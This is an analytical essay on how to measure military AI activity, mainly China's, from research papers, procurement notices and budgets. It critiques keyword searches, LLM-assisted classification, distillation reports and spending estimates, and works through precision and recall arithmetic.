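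Widder and colleagues would object to calling those theorems false positives. They examined 7,187 Pentagon grant documents from 2007 to 2023 and argue that "basic research", supposedly done without a particular application in mind, is tied to war from the start. Applicants for one fellowship are asked for "blue sky" ideas, but the ideas must relate to national security. An Army call for research on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, mentions artillery targeting as a possible use. This is persuasive evidence of why the Pentagon funds the research. But the documents are invitations to apply, so they cannot show what the winners produced. A paper with no foreseeable military use is still a false positive when estimating what an army can do, regardless of who funded it.

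The funding test also misses military work done without an outside grant, such as research by salaried officers or by a contractor spending its own money. It can miss work done for prizes too. In 2020 the PLA Rocket Force launched a $1.1 million competition in which university teams developed image recognition that could help guide missiles. A team that later published its method might have had no grant to acknowledge.

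### What it is about

The content test classifies papers by subject, usually by searching for keywords. Its most important false negatives are papers on civilian methods that armies later adopt. For example, a paper on recognising vehicles for self-driving cars may not mention war, even if an army later retrains the model to find trucks to attack. False positives include papers that mention defence once, in a list of possible applications. The results also depend on the definition of military content. Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists distinguish weapons research from other military research, and put work on Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, in the non-weapons group because the university had not fitted any weapons to it.

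*Military Applications of Machine Learning* (Galán, Carrasco and LaTorre, 2022) shows how much the results depend on the search. The study reappeared online in 2024, but its data end in 2021. The authors searched Web of Science for records containing both "machine learning" and a word beginning with "military", then kept the 525 they judged relevant, without saying how many they rejected. Of the five themes they report for the years since 2016, three are about soldiers' minds and bodies: psychological and behavioural disorders, "soldier analytics" (which includes predicting suicide risk) and military medicine. The other two are machine-learning techniques, and AI with robotics.

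A reader could easily conclude that armies mostly use machine learning for health care. However, the same study classes 161 of the 525 papers as electrical engineering, or 31 percent, and only 19 as psychiatry, or 3.6 percent. The contrast probably comes from the way the software builds themes. It links keywords that appear together, using this formula:

> Link strength = (papers with both keywords)² ÷ (papers with the first keyword × papers with the second)

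Suppose 20 papers have the keyword "veterans", 20 have "trauma" and 15 have both. The link is 225 ÷ 400, or 0.56. If 150 papers have "deep learning", 40 have "drones" and 30 have both, the link is 900 ÷ 6,000, or 0.15. The second pair shares twice as many papers but has a much weaker link, because "deep learning" also appears in 120 papers without "drones". A small medical field with its own vocabulary can therefore form a theme as easily as a large engineering field.

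The search words also favour medical papers. Doctors write "military" to describe their patients, but an engineer can describe a weapon's software without using the word. Murdick and colleagues list a Chinese navy paper titled "Novel method for extracting features of MPSK signal"; MPSK is a way of encoding data in radio waves. Galán and colleagues' search would find such a paper only if both of their terms appeared in its abstract or keywords. A search for "radar" and "target recognition" would probably produce different themes, along with a lot of civilian radar research.

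Galán and colleagues offer another explanation, that governments have less reason to restrict medical research. Both explanations are probably right. An analyst can test the effect of vocabulary by rerunning the search with other words, but no search will recover papers that a government kept secret. Either way, this collection is a poor basis for ranking states. The organisations with especially well-cited papers in it include Harvard Medical School and a veterans' hospital system in San Diego, so a ranking would partly compare countries' military medicine.

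### Chinese military papers that use American models

In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and reported that military researchers had trained Chinese AI systems on the outputs of American ones (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and added about two dozen cases.

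Most of the papers concern distillation, in which developers collect a large "teacher" model's answers and train a smaller "student" model on them. The student costs less to run and can work on a closed network, which makes it attractive to armed forces.

The clearest case is a 2025 paper from PLA Unit 96941. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model to run inside military networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) adds that they found no significant difference between the two models' summaries. This is good evidence that PLA researchers have used an American model in this way and were satisfied with the result. It isn't clear what sort of unit 96941 is. Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare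 unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, whose units have cover numbers beginning with 96.

Some of the other examples fit the headline less well. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones, and the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for target recognition at sea, but the story doesn't mention an American teacher model in either case. The North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, but for a program that sorts social media posts. Its paper has a military affiliation, but the work it describes is civilian or perhaps for policing.

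Cheung's article also has problems with its references. Cheung describes one paper as an attempt to hide distillation from detectors, but the title and Cheung's own note indicate that the paper is about planting backdoors in a model that several parties train together. Three other references appear to have swapped places, so the one for the social media program leads to a paper on attacking military command systems. These are probably clerical slips, but they matter because neither Cheung nor Reuters published a full list of the papers, so the notes are the main way to check the claims.

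Reuters calls the technique "widely used" by researchers linked to the PLA, but the sample cannot establish that. Neither publication gives the search terms, the databases or the number of papers read and excluded. Nearly all papers collected because they involve distillation will involve it, however rare it is elsewhere. Going by Murdick and colleagues' figures, the Chinese security forces published around 8,000 AI papers in 2019 alone. Eighty documents over several years would be less than 1 percent of such output, although a full search might find many more.

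A random sample would give a much better estimate. If an analyst drew 400 PLA-affiliated AI papers at random and 20 of them used outputs from American models, the true share would probably lie between 3 and 7 percent. Comparing them with civilian papers would also help. Reuters' later review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published in November 2026, describes distillation as a mainstream practice in Chinese industry. Using the technique therefore doesn't indicate that a project is military, and PLA researchers may be doing what other Chinese engineers do.

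Cheung expects the papers to understate current abilities, because one to two years pass between the work and its publication and Chinese institutions have reasons to hide their reliance on American models. That seems right about what researchers know how to do, but it doesn't follow that operational units have the resulting models.

### Comparing states

No published study appears to compare military-affiliated AI papers across states. The closest is *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an early edition of Stanford's survey, which compares papers by type of institution. Outside universities, government institutions contributed the most peer-reviewed AI papers in China (15.6 percent) and the European Union (17.2 percent) in 2019, while companies contributed the most in the United States (19.2 percent). The survey has no military category, and a PLA university could reasonably count as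 either academic or governmental.

States are hard to compare fairly because they organise military research differently. The PLA runs 37 universities, whereas the Pentagon funds many civilian ones, so the affiliation test would exaggerate China's share of military research and the funding test would exaggerate America's. The existing lists don't help, since they cover China, Russia and Iran but leave out states such as France and Israel. The best study would apply both tests to every country and publish both totals. Even that would miss most of Ukraine's work, because a start-up that sells guidance modules has little reason to write papers.

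The same project can also count as military research for two rivals. Datenna's *Research Security with Chinese Entities Continues to Trouble U.S. Institutions* (2026) cites a congressional committee's finding that 1,400 Pentagon-funded projects involved Chinese institutions or people connected to them. About 700 of these involved universities with direct links to the PLA. Papers from those 700 would count as American military research under the funding test and as Chinese military research under a broad affiliation test.

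### Secret patents and other missing work

Patents normally make inventions public, but governments can keep some inventions secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the American government can order an inventor to keep an application secret, and the patent office then withholds the patent for as long as the order lasts. China keeps a separate class of defence patents out of the ordinary public records unless it declassifies them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Dozens of American universities maintain partnerships with Chinese military-linked entities*, the Beijing Institute of Technology has more defence patents than any other Chinese university. A count of public patents therefore probably understates its work more than an ordinary university's.

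The same institution can conduct both classified and open research. Carnegie Mellon requires by default that researchers be free to publish military-funded work, but it allows restricted projects in its "semi-autonomous units" and, by exception, in academic departments. Published papers might therefore fairly represent the research in some parts of the university while showing almost nothing of the research in others.

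Companies can withhold work even when no secrecy order requires it. A contractor that trains an image-recognition model on an army's drone footage would help its competitors by publishing the method, and might help the enemy too. The unpublished work is unlikely to resemble the published work, because firms and governments have most reason to withhold the results that are most useful in combat. An analyst therefore cannot correct for secrecy by adding a fixed percentage to every count.

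### When the papers stop

A sudden stop in publication can be a sign of military research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. He was right, but his evidence was unusually good, because fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics and its leading researchers had all stopped publishing at the same time.

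Most declines are harder to interpret. Murdick and colleagues found that the number of papers by the Chinese security forces on all subjects fell by about 3 percent a year from 2017 to 2019. Much of this drop may reflect the databases rather than growing secrecy, because the worldwide total in the same databases also fell, by almost 2 percent a year. The forces' AI papers meanwhile rose by 18 percent a year, so the forces were not generally withdrawing from publishing on AI. Murdick and colleagues also take the armed police's small output as a sign that more of its research is secret, though the armed police may simply do less research.

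Reorganisations can also produce a false decline in publications. China dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024, so a search for that name will find fewer and fewer papers, and eventually none, even if the same people are still publishing under a new affiliation.

To tell whether research has become secret or declined, an analyst can track the researchers. If they keep their posts, recruit students and attend conferences but no longer publish on target recognition, secrecy is the more likely explanation. If they move to other subjects or leave, the programme has probably shrunk. The analyst can also compare topics, because secrecy should remove papers on targeting but leave those on military medicine, whereas a general budget cut should reduce both.

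Contracts provide a check that does not depend on anyone's willingness to publish research. The Seven Sons and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are among the top winners in CSET's data on PLA contract awards for AI. If one of them stopped publishing on target recognition but kept winning contracts for it, secrecy would be a much better explanation than a decline in its research.

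## Reading military procurement records

An army that buys from outside suppliers has to tell them what it wants, and it often announces who won the contract. These award notices identify firms and universities that work for the army even if they never publish a paper about that work. CSET has published three studies of PLA procurement notices, two using award notices and one using requests for proposals (RFPs). Together, the studies are probably the fullest public account of what the Chinese military buys in AI.

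The earliest study, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), also has the simplest method. It started with 66,207 records that the PLA and China's state-owned arms companies had published between March and December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of contract awards, for goods ranging from toilet seats to finished combat drones. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords (the English abbreviation "AI" and 13 Chinese terms such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "automatic") and got 523 hits. They read these and removed 180 that were irrelevant. For example, some hits for "learning" were about military education rather than machine learning, and some for "automatic" were about drilling equipment. The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9 percent of the public awards.

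### From notices to a dataset

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, handed much of the reading to software. They found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 2,090 gave a value, and the values came to $535.5 million. Their method has six steps:

1. **Collect the notices.** The researchers gathered announcements of winning bids and of purchases from a single chosen supplier. The PLA issued most of them, and state-owned arms companies issued the rest.
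2. **Filter by keyword.** Software kept any notice that contained one of several hundred Chinese terms, such as "neural network", "unmanned" or "target recognition".
3. **Classify each notice twice.** A second set of keyword lists sorted the project titles into AI and non-AI. Separately, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini judged each notice against a written definition.
4. **Send disagreements to a person.** If the lists and the model gave the same answer, it stood. If they differed, a human annotator decided.
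5. **Extract the details.** The same model pulled out the project title, the winner, the value and the other bidders. The researchers checked a subset by hand, but they do not give its size or an error rate.
6. **Credit subsidiaries' contracts to their parents.** The researchers looked up the winners' websites and company registrations, and combined the firms that acknowledged a common parent.

One of the contracts was for a "Data Processing and Fusion Algorithm Module". The word "algorithm" would pass the first filter, and "data", "algorithm" and "module" are all on the list of AI words for titles. If the language model also classified the notice as AI-related, it would enter the dataset without anyone reading it. The winner was the 54th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned electronics company, so the last step would add the contract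 to CETC's total.

### Why a good filter can be mostly wrong

AI contracts are rare, which makes them hard to find accurately. Suppose that 1.9 percent of the 18,354 contracts from 2020 truly concern AI, or 349 of them. Suppose also that a filter misses 5 percent of the AI contracts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will find 331 of the 349. But it will also flag 900 of the 18,005 contracts that have nothing to do with AI:

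> Precision = correct hits ÷ all hits = 331 ÷ (331 + 900) = 27 percent

Almost three-quarters of the contracts this filter flags are false positives, even though someone could truthfully call it 95 percent accurate. To reach 90 percent precision, it could wrongly flag only about one in 500 irrelevant contracts.

These error rates are assumptions, and the 2021 keywords had a much lower false-alarm rate. By the researchers' own judgement, the keywords wrongly flagged 180 of about 18,000 contracts, or 1 percent. Precision was 66 percent before anyone read the flagged contracts, and reading them presumably raised it a good deal.

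The recall of the keyword search, meaning the share of AI contracts it found, is unknown because Fedasiuk and colleagues do not report reading any of the 17,831 contracts that the keywords rejected. Many Chinese notices also describe the product in vague terms like "a certain type", so a title search could easily miss some AI contracts. An analyst could estimate how many were missed by reading 500 of the rejected contracts, chosen at random. If five of them, or 1 percent, concerned AI, the estimate would be 178 missed contracts, and the keywords would have found about 66 percent of the total. With only five cases in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 86 percent.

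### What the second check repairs

A second classifier can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose we add one to the example with the same 5 percent error rates, and a person who is always right settles the disagreements. If the two classifiers make their errors independently, they will both wrongly flag only 45 contracts unrelated to AI, and about 89 percent of the final list will be correct. But if the second classifier repeats half of the first one's 900 false alarms, the person will never see those 450 contracts, because the classifiers agreed on them, and precision will fall to about 44 percent.

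The language model in the CSET method probably helps correct the cruder mistakes of the keyword lists. The list of non-AI words includes the Chinese character for electricity, which is also the first character of the words for "electronic" and "electromagnetic". A title about recognising electromagnetic signals would therefore match both lists, and the study gives no rule for titles that match both. If the keywords rejected the notice and the model accepted it, a person would review it and could correct the error.

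The model probably won't catch many false alarms from words like "data", "software" and "server", which are on the list of AI words for titles. The definition that McFaul and colleagues gave it covers any notice that may involve AI-enabled systems, "hardware that may incorporate or enable" them, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. A model that follows this definition will probably accept a good deal of ordinary computing. Its result will then match the keywords, so no person will check the notice.

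The first filter will classify a notice for an ordinary server as AI-related if it has "server" in its title and mentions the "Intelligent Platform Management Interface", though "server" alone would not be enough. The interface is a standard for monitoring servers remotely, and it has nothing to do with AI except the word "intelligent". The model then has to classify whether a server is hardware that may enable AI, which it literally is. Award notices are often too short to include such details, so this may have happened rarely. RFPs tend to be longer, and CSET later used the same method on them.

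The broad scope was deliberate, and it is defensible for finding the PLA's suppliers, since a firm that cleans and labels sensor data may matter as much as one that trains models. But describing the total as "2,857 AI contracts" would be misleading, because it is closer to a count of contracts for AI, drones, simulators and data systems.

### What human reading lets through

People also make errors when they judge contracts. Fedasiuk and colleagues give seven examples of AI-related contracts for electronic warfare. One is for the "autonomous and controllable transformation" of configuration software at what is probably a space launch centre. The phrase looks like a translation of *zizhu kekong*, a stock Chinese expression for replacing foreign technology with technology that China controls. *Zizhu*, one of the 14 keywords, can mean "autonomous", but here it probably refers to China's independence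 from foreign technology. Another of the seven is for a device that automatically switches optical fibre lines, which sounds like ordinary automation rather than AI.

The largest category in the study is intelligent and autonomous vehicles, with 121 of the 343 contracts. The researchers counted off-the-shelf drones as AI-related, and they acknowledge that it is unclear what makes most of these vehicles "intelligent". They also included in this category a project to calculate how deep a projectile penetrates from seismic waves. So the study doesn't show that 35 percent of the PLA's AI purchases were for machines that navigate by themselves.

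To check their categories, the researchers had Elicit, an AI research assistant, label the contracts too. Its labels matched theirs half the time. After one researcher reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels, agreement rose to 62 percent, leaving about 130 contracts in dispute. Elicit may have been bad at the task in 2021. But with so many labels uncertain, the study's counts of 38 contracts for maintenance and logistics and 29 for information and electronic warfare are too close to support ranking one category above the other.

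Paraphrase can also change what a contract seems to be. One passage describes the PLA's ground force spending $900,000 on "drone swarm targets", while an appendix lists the force's most expensive public AI contract as $890,000 for developing a drone swarm. These are almost certainly the same contract, since the force had no larger public AI contract. Practice targets for air-defence crews are a very different purchase from an attack swarm, although building one might teach engineers something about the other.

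Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the PLA had made "extraordinary progress" in procuring AI, and that most of its suppliers were private companies founded after 2010. The finding about suppliers is fairly solid because it depends on company records, but the finding about progress is weaker. The researchers treat contract awards as a sign of capability, reasoning that an army wouldn't spend limited money on things it did not find useful. But armies do buy things that turn out not to work, and the average contract was worth only $240,000. The researchers themselves suspect that the biggest AI programmes are classified.

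### Who wins the contracts

Award notices are most useful for identifying who supplies the PLA. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts each and found that the traditional defence sector still leads. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, CETC won 90, and the defence-linked universities known as the Seven Sons together won 114. Of the 15 most successful organisations, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

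They also found an emerging group that they call nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that do not report any state ownership. How important this group looks depends on what one counts:

| Measure, among the 338 organisations | Nontraditional vendors' share |
|---|---|
| Organisations | 72 percent (243 of 338) |
| Contracts | About 48 percent (764 of roughly 1,600) |
| Contract value, where published | 26 percent ($100.8 million of $387.1 million) |

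(The total of 1,600 is an estimate. The study gives 423 contracts for research institutions, and its averages imply about 410 for state-owned companies.)

The study's summary leads with the first measure, "close to three-quarters", which the method inflates most. The method credits subsidiaries to their parents, so CETC's many institutes count as one organisation, and 44 bidders from the Chinese Academy of Sciences count as another. Small private firms seldom belong to such groups, so nearly all of them are still counted separately. The share of value is a better guide to where the money goes, though it leaves out notices without a price.

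Whether a vendor counts as nontraditional also depends on what companies disclose. iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, was the most successful nontraditional vendor. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its stake to a group whose ultimate owners included iFlytek executives. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and expect that many nontraditional vendors have informal or hidden links to the state.

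McFaul and colleagues draw a doubtful inference from bidders' success rates. Nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned companies won 63 percent. The researchers suggest that this challenges the idea that state-owned companies face little competition. But the comparison includes only organisations that won at least twice, so it leaves out every firm that kept bidding and losing. If nine private firms out of ten never won anything, the tenth could still have a success rate of 61 percent. The notices also list no more than three bidders each. The researchers acknowledge that the data on losing bids are incomplete, but excluding the losers seems to me a bigger problem than they recognise.

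The awards provide a check on lists of defence-linked universities. Of the 51 universities that won two or more contracts, ASPI's tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and it omitted eight. One of the eight, Beijing University of Technology, won a contract for prototype hardware to help swarms navigate together. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated low risk, won five contracts. That doesn't necessarily make it a military institution, but an analyst who relied on the tracker would have missed the connection.

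McFaul and colleagues decline to say whether government policy caused the spread of suppliers, or whether their notices represent the PLA's AI purchases as a whole. The notices also can't show much about use. The study's best example of a private firm supplying a complete weapon system is Sichuan Tengden's TB-001 combat drone, and the evidence that the PLA uses it comes from the drone's missions around Japan and Taiwan.

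### Growth, real and apparent

The PLA published 1,039 of the AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues report this as a 16 percent rise, but an increase of 210 from 1,039 is 20 percent. They may have divided by the later total, which gives 16.8 percent. They correctly calculate the rise in value, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, as 12.5 percent.

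The study compares only these months because it is missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023. It says that this gap prevents definitive conclusions, but on the next page it concludes that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI procurement. That may well be true, but the study does not report how many notices the PLA published in total. If the total also rose by 20 percent, AI's share of purchasing did not change. The PLA might also have started publishing a larger fraction of its contracts.

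The two award studies' totals, 343 and 2,857 AI contracts, can't be compared directly. The first covers eight months and the second covers two years. The monthly rate still appears to nearly triple, from about 43 to 119, but the studies counted differently. The earlier one used 14 keywords and removed doubtful cases by hand, while the later one used hundreds of keywords and counted data processing. The buyers also differed. The PLA's five service branches awarded only a fifth of the public contracts in the earlier collection, which came mostly from state arms companies and research institutes. In the later collection, the PLA was usually the buyer.

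CSET has put the raw contract data from *Harnessed Lightning* online, so a researcher could measure how much of the rise is real by running the newer method on the older contracts. If it flagged 900 of them, most of the apparent growth would come from the method, whereas if it flagged 350, most would be genuine.

### What requests can add

Probasco and colleagues applied the 2025 method to requests from the same two years and found more than 9,000 documents. These include early disclosures of what a unit intends to buy, requests for price quotations and open tenders. A single purchase could produce several documents, and the researchers do not mention merging duplicates, so the number of projects may be much smaller.

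The researchers chose not to count requests by technique or by military task. Some requests give too little detail to classify, and others combine several techniques, so the counts could have been misleading. The disputes over Elicit's labels show why this decision is reasonable. However, the findings then rest on phrases like "a number of" and "many". Readers can't tell whether the PLA made ten requests for submarine detection or several hundred, and they have no citations to follow.

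The most prominent finding is that the PLA wants AI to counter American strengths, especially at sea and in space. It requested ways to identify submarines by sonar, predict underwater temperatures, track satellites and interfere with their signals. The pattern fits what China would need in a war over Taiwan, but part of it comes from the researchers' assumptions. They could not tell which maritime requests were for research or routine safety, so they assumed all had a military or security purpose. They also counted some ocean-data projects that did not mention AI, because somebody could apply AI to the data later. Requests about maintaining computer networks also seldom mentioned AI techniques.

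Procurement requests are more convincing evidence of a military's interests when their details are unusual. In one request, the PLA asked for a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, with tools to replace faces in videos and generate synthetic scenes. In another, it asked for four models for detecting such deepfakes and three sets of test data. These requests are hard to explain except by a real interest in making and detecting fake media.

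Precise figures in a procurement request do not always reflect precise knowledge, though. Requests for security systems at bases were strikingly similar, and they commonly required cameras that recognise faces, in one case with up to 97 percent accuracy from a side view. Such figures could come from a shared template or a supplier's brochure. They describe what the buyer requested, so nobody should quote them as the performance of Chinese military cameras.

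Secrecy probably hides a larger share of requests than of awards. In the 2020 records, which listed classified documents by name, buyers had classified 12 percent of award notices, 30 percent of bid solicitations and 52 percent of statements of requirements. This makes some sense, because a description of what a unit needs can reveal a weakness that the name of a winning firm does not. If the same was true in 2023 and 2024, the public requests leave out much of what the PLA wanted, and probably the most sensitive part.

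As Probasco and colleagues say, the requests do not show adoption, but they may help other researchers decide where to look for it. Researchers could next match requests with awards, since CSET has both for the same two years, but none of the three studies reports such a match. A unit that requested a sonar classifier, awarded a contract for it and then ordered more from the same supplier has probably found it useful.

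### Requests that name a model

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China had spent seven months on the inquiry. They were mainly interested in American companies that use such models, and got documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. But they also examined Chinese military purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five notices:

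| Date | What the Chinese military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network, adaptable for local use | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models for writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
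| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range, where personnel practise attacks on computer systems | DeepSeek |

These notices name a large language model, so they avoid the worst problem of classification, which is guessing whether "intelligent" means AI. The models also already exist, so there is much less of the usual doubt about whether a supplier could deliver. Probasco and colleagues had independently found requests for DeepSeek's models in the 2023–2024 documents, which makes it more likely that the interest is real and lasting.

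The evidence still shows only demand. As IANS points out, the committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. The May document was only a request for comments, which buyers typically issue before they settle the terms. Readers also can't infer how common such requests are from five notices chosen for a report that argues for restrictions on Chinese models. CSET would have left the medical notice out of its datasets, because its definition excludes medical systems.

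Open-weight models are also hard to track through procurement records. A unit can download DeepSeek for free, and if it already has suitable computers, it need not publish a notice. The January notice was for servers, and the other projects may have involved paying a contractor to install and adapt the models. Procurement records will therefore show hardware purchases and integration work much better than the spread of the software. A lack of notices is poor evidence that a unit doesn't use a model.

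The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. From these visits they inferred, with moderate confidence, that Zhipu and the unit had some kind of link. This evidence is separate from the purchases, and IANS notes that the report does not say what the visitors discussed. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees drew on classified briefings, so outsiders cannot check some of the inquiry.

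### American and European records

Comparing CSET's counts with a keyword search of American contracts would not be fair. Fedasiuk and colleagues warn that China and the United States define AI differently and disclose different amounts about their purchases. The Pentagon's 2020 definition, for example, covers machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, including decades-old autopilots.

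American federal databases are in most ways better for this kind of research. They give each supplier an identification number, usually name its parent company and attach a code for the type of product. They also record later changes to a contract, so an analyst can often see whether the Pentagon extended or cancelled it. An extension does not prove that a system works, but it is more evidence than a Chinese award notice usually provides. The Pentagon's award data appear about 90 days late and omit classified contracts. The product codes do not reliably separate AI from other software and research, so the analyst still has to search the descriptions, which brings the same problems of precision and recall.

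The European Union publishes tenders and awards from its member states in a shared database, Tenders Electronic Daily, which uses standard product codes and many languages. But its rules for defence purchases require publication only above a threshold of a little over €400,000 for equipment and services, and member states can exempt a contract to protect their essential security interests. The average contract in the 2025 CSET study was worth about $256,000, so a European army could make most purchases of that size without a notice in the database. Some would appear on national websites instead, but coverage varies by country.

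A researcher who counted only the contracts in the common database could easily conclude that European armies buy far less AI than the PLA, even though much of the difference comes from the publication threshold. The researcher could make a better comparison by using one definition of AI for every country, dropping all contracts below the highest publication threshold, and having people who read the relevant languages check a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected notices. Applying that threshold would exclude most of the Chinese contracts, because so many are small.

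## Estimating spending and computing power

Analysts can use a list of contracts to estimate how much a military spends on AI. They can add up the prices of the contracts that show one, or estimate AI's share of all purchases and multiply it by the budget. Fedasiuk and colleagues' study of Chinese contracts from 2020 contains the numbers for both methods, and the second gives a total more than 20 times as large as the first.

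### Two estimates from the same Chinese contracts

Of the 343 AI-related contracts in the study, 205 showed a price, and the average was $240,000:

> Visible spending = 205 × $240,000 = about $49 million in eight months, or $74 million a year

If the other 138 contracts were worth as much on average, the total would be $82 million, or $123 million a year.

Fedasiuk and colleagues multiplied instead. Equipment took 41 percent of China's military budget in 2017, the last year for which the government gave details. They applied that percentage to the official 2021 budget of $209 billion, which gives an equipment budget of about $86 billion, and then took 1.9 percent of it, because 1.9 percent of the public contracts concerned AI:

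> Estimated spending = $86 billion × 1.9 percent = about $1.6 billion a year

Even with the missing prices filled in, the second estimate is 13 times the first, mainly because 1.9 percent is a share of the number of contracts, not of their value. Applying it to the equipment budget assumes that AI contracts cost as much on average as everything else the PLA buys, including warships and fighters. Spread over 343 contracts in eight months, the estimate comes to about $3.1 million per contract, slightly more than the $3 million price of the most expensive AI contract with a published price.

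Secret programmes could explain the gap. If AI also made up 1.9 percent of the classified award notices in the collection, there would be about 48 secret AI contracts, and they would have to average roughly $20 million each to bring the total up to the estimate. A drone or satellite programme could easily cost that much, and some secret programmes may not appear in the collection. But most of the $1.6 billion depends on this guess about contracts that no outsider has seen.

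The estimate also depends on whose contracts the analyst counts. When arms companies and research institutes are left out, about one in 20 contracts of the PLA's five service branches concerned AI. Using 5 percent instead of 1.9 percent would raise the estimate to $4.3 billion. A good reason to use the branches' share is that an arms company's order for a component is already part of the price of the weapon it sells to the PLA. However, like the 1.9 percent, the 5 percent is a share of contracts rather than money, so the higher estimate is no more reliable.

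### Whether $1.6 billion is a floor

Fedasiuk and colleagues describe their estimate as a floor, so CSET's summary of the study puts PLA spending on AI at "more than $1.6 billion each year". They expect the actual figure to be higher because AI is still an emerging technology, so more of the money goes to research than to purchases, and because the most expensive projects are probably classified.

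These are good reasons to think that the PLA spends more than the visible $74 million a year. They don't show that it spends more than $1.6 billion, because the multiplication already adds about $1.5 billion for unseen spending. If AI contracts, including the secret ones, were worth half as much on average as other contracts, the estimate would fall to about $800 million. The $1.6 billion estimate could be too high or too low, so it isn't a floor. The sum of the visible contracts is much closer to one, although some of them probably had nothing to do with AI.

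Fedasiuk and colleagues cite, as an upper limit, an earlier CSET estimate that China spent no more than about $2.7 billion on defence-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". But that figure is for research and the $1.6 billion is for equipment, so they can't be the upper and lower limits of the same quantity. A full total would include both kinds of spending.

The study concludes that Chinese military spending on AI was probably about equal to American spending. It cites estimates that the Pentagon spent $0.8–1.3 billion on AI in 2020, plus $1.7–3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. The comparison depends on whether drones are counted, since 121 of the 343 Chinese contracts were for vehicles, mostly aircraft. With drones included on both sides, the American total is $2.5–4.8 billion, well above China's $1.6 billion. Without them, the Chinese figure falls to about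 $1.0 billion, which is within the American range for AI. The claim of parity therefore holds for AI without drones, if one accepts the multiplication behind the Chinese figures.

### Prices and spending outside the budget

These comparisons convert yuan into dollars at the market exchange rate, but many things cost less in China, especially labour. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity, a conversion rate based on what each currency buys. Fedasiuk and colleagues note that the Chinese AI contracts look small even after such a correction.

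A single price correction for the whole budget works poorly for AI, because AI projects buy both cheap labour and expensive imported hardware. Suppose a $240,000 project spends half its money on engineers who cost half as much as Americans, and half on foreign chips at the world price. The same project would cost $360,000 in the United States, so the correction is 1.5. It would be 2 for a project that spent everything on engineers and 1 for a project that bought only chips, or less than 1 if export controls forced the buyer to pay smugglers more than the world price.

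China's published military budget also "omits several major categories of expenditures", according to a finding quoted by Fedasiuk and colleagues. If the true equipment budget were 10 percent larger, and AI's share of the hidden part were the same, the multiplied estimate would rise by $160 million. The state has also given many of the PLA's private suppliers capital, equipment or staff, so some of the cost of developing their products may appear in the accounts of an industrial fund or a local government.

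In the United States, private investors pay for some of the development of military machine learning. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, cites estimates that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. If a start-up uses this money to write guidance software, nothing appears in the Pentagon's budget until the Pentagon buys the product. But adding private investment to the budget would count some costs twice, because firms try to recover development costs in the prices they charge.

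### American budgets for 2026 and 2027

The Pentagon publishes far more detail about its spending than the PLA does, but its documents don't give a clear total for AI. For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, explain that this is not an AI budget, because the figure includes the full cost of unmanned and remotely operated drones and weapons but leaves out AI for surveillance, for predicting repairs and for office work.

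The 2027 budget request has separate lines for AI and autonomy. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars, taken from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026).

| Line | Requested | Part in two special programmes | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and joint command and control | 58.5 | 46.0 (AI infrastructure) | 12.5 |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | 39.2 (Drone Dominance) | 14.8 |
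| Defence against drones | 20.6 | 14.4 (Drone Dominance) | 6.2 |

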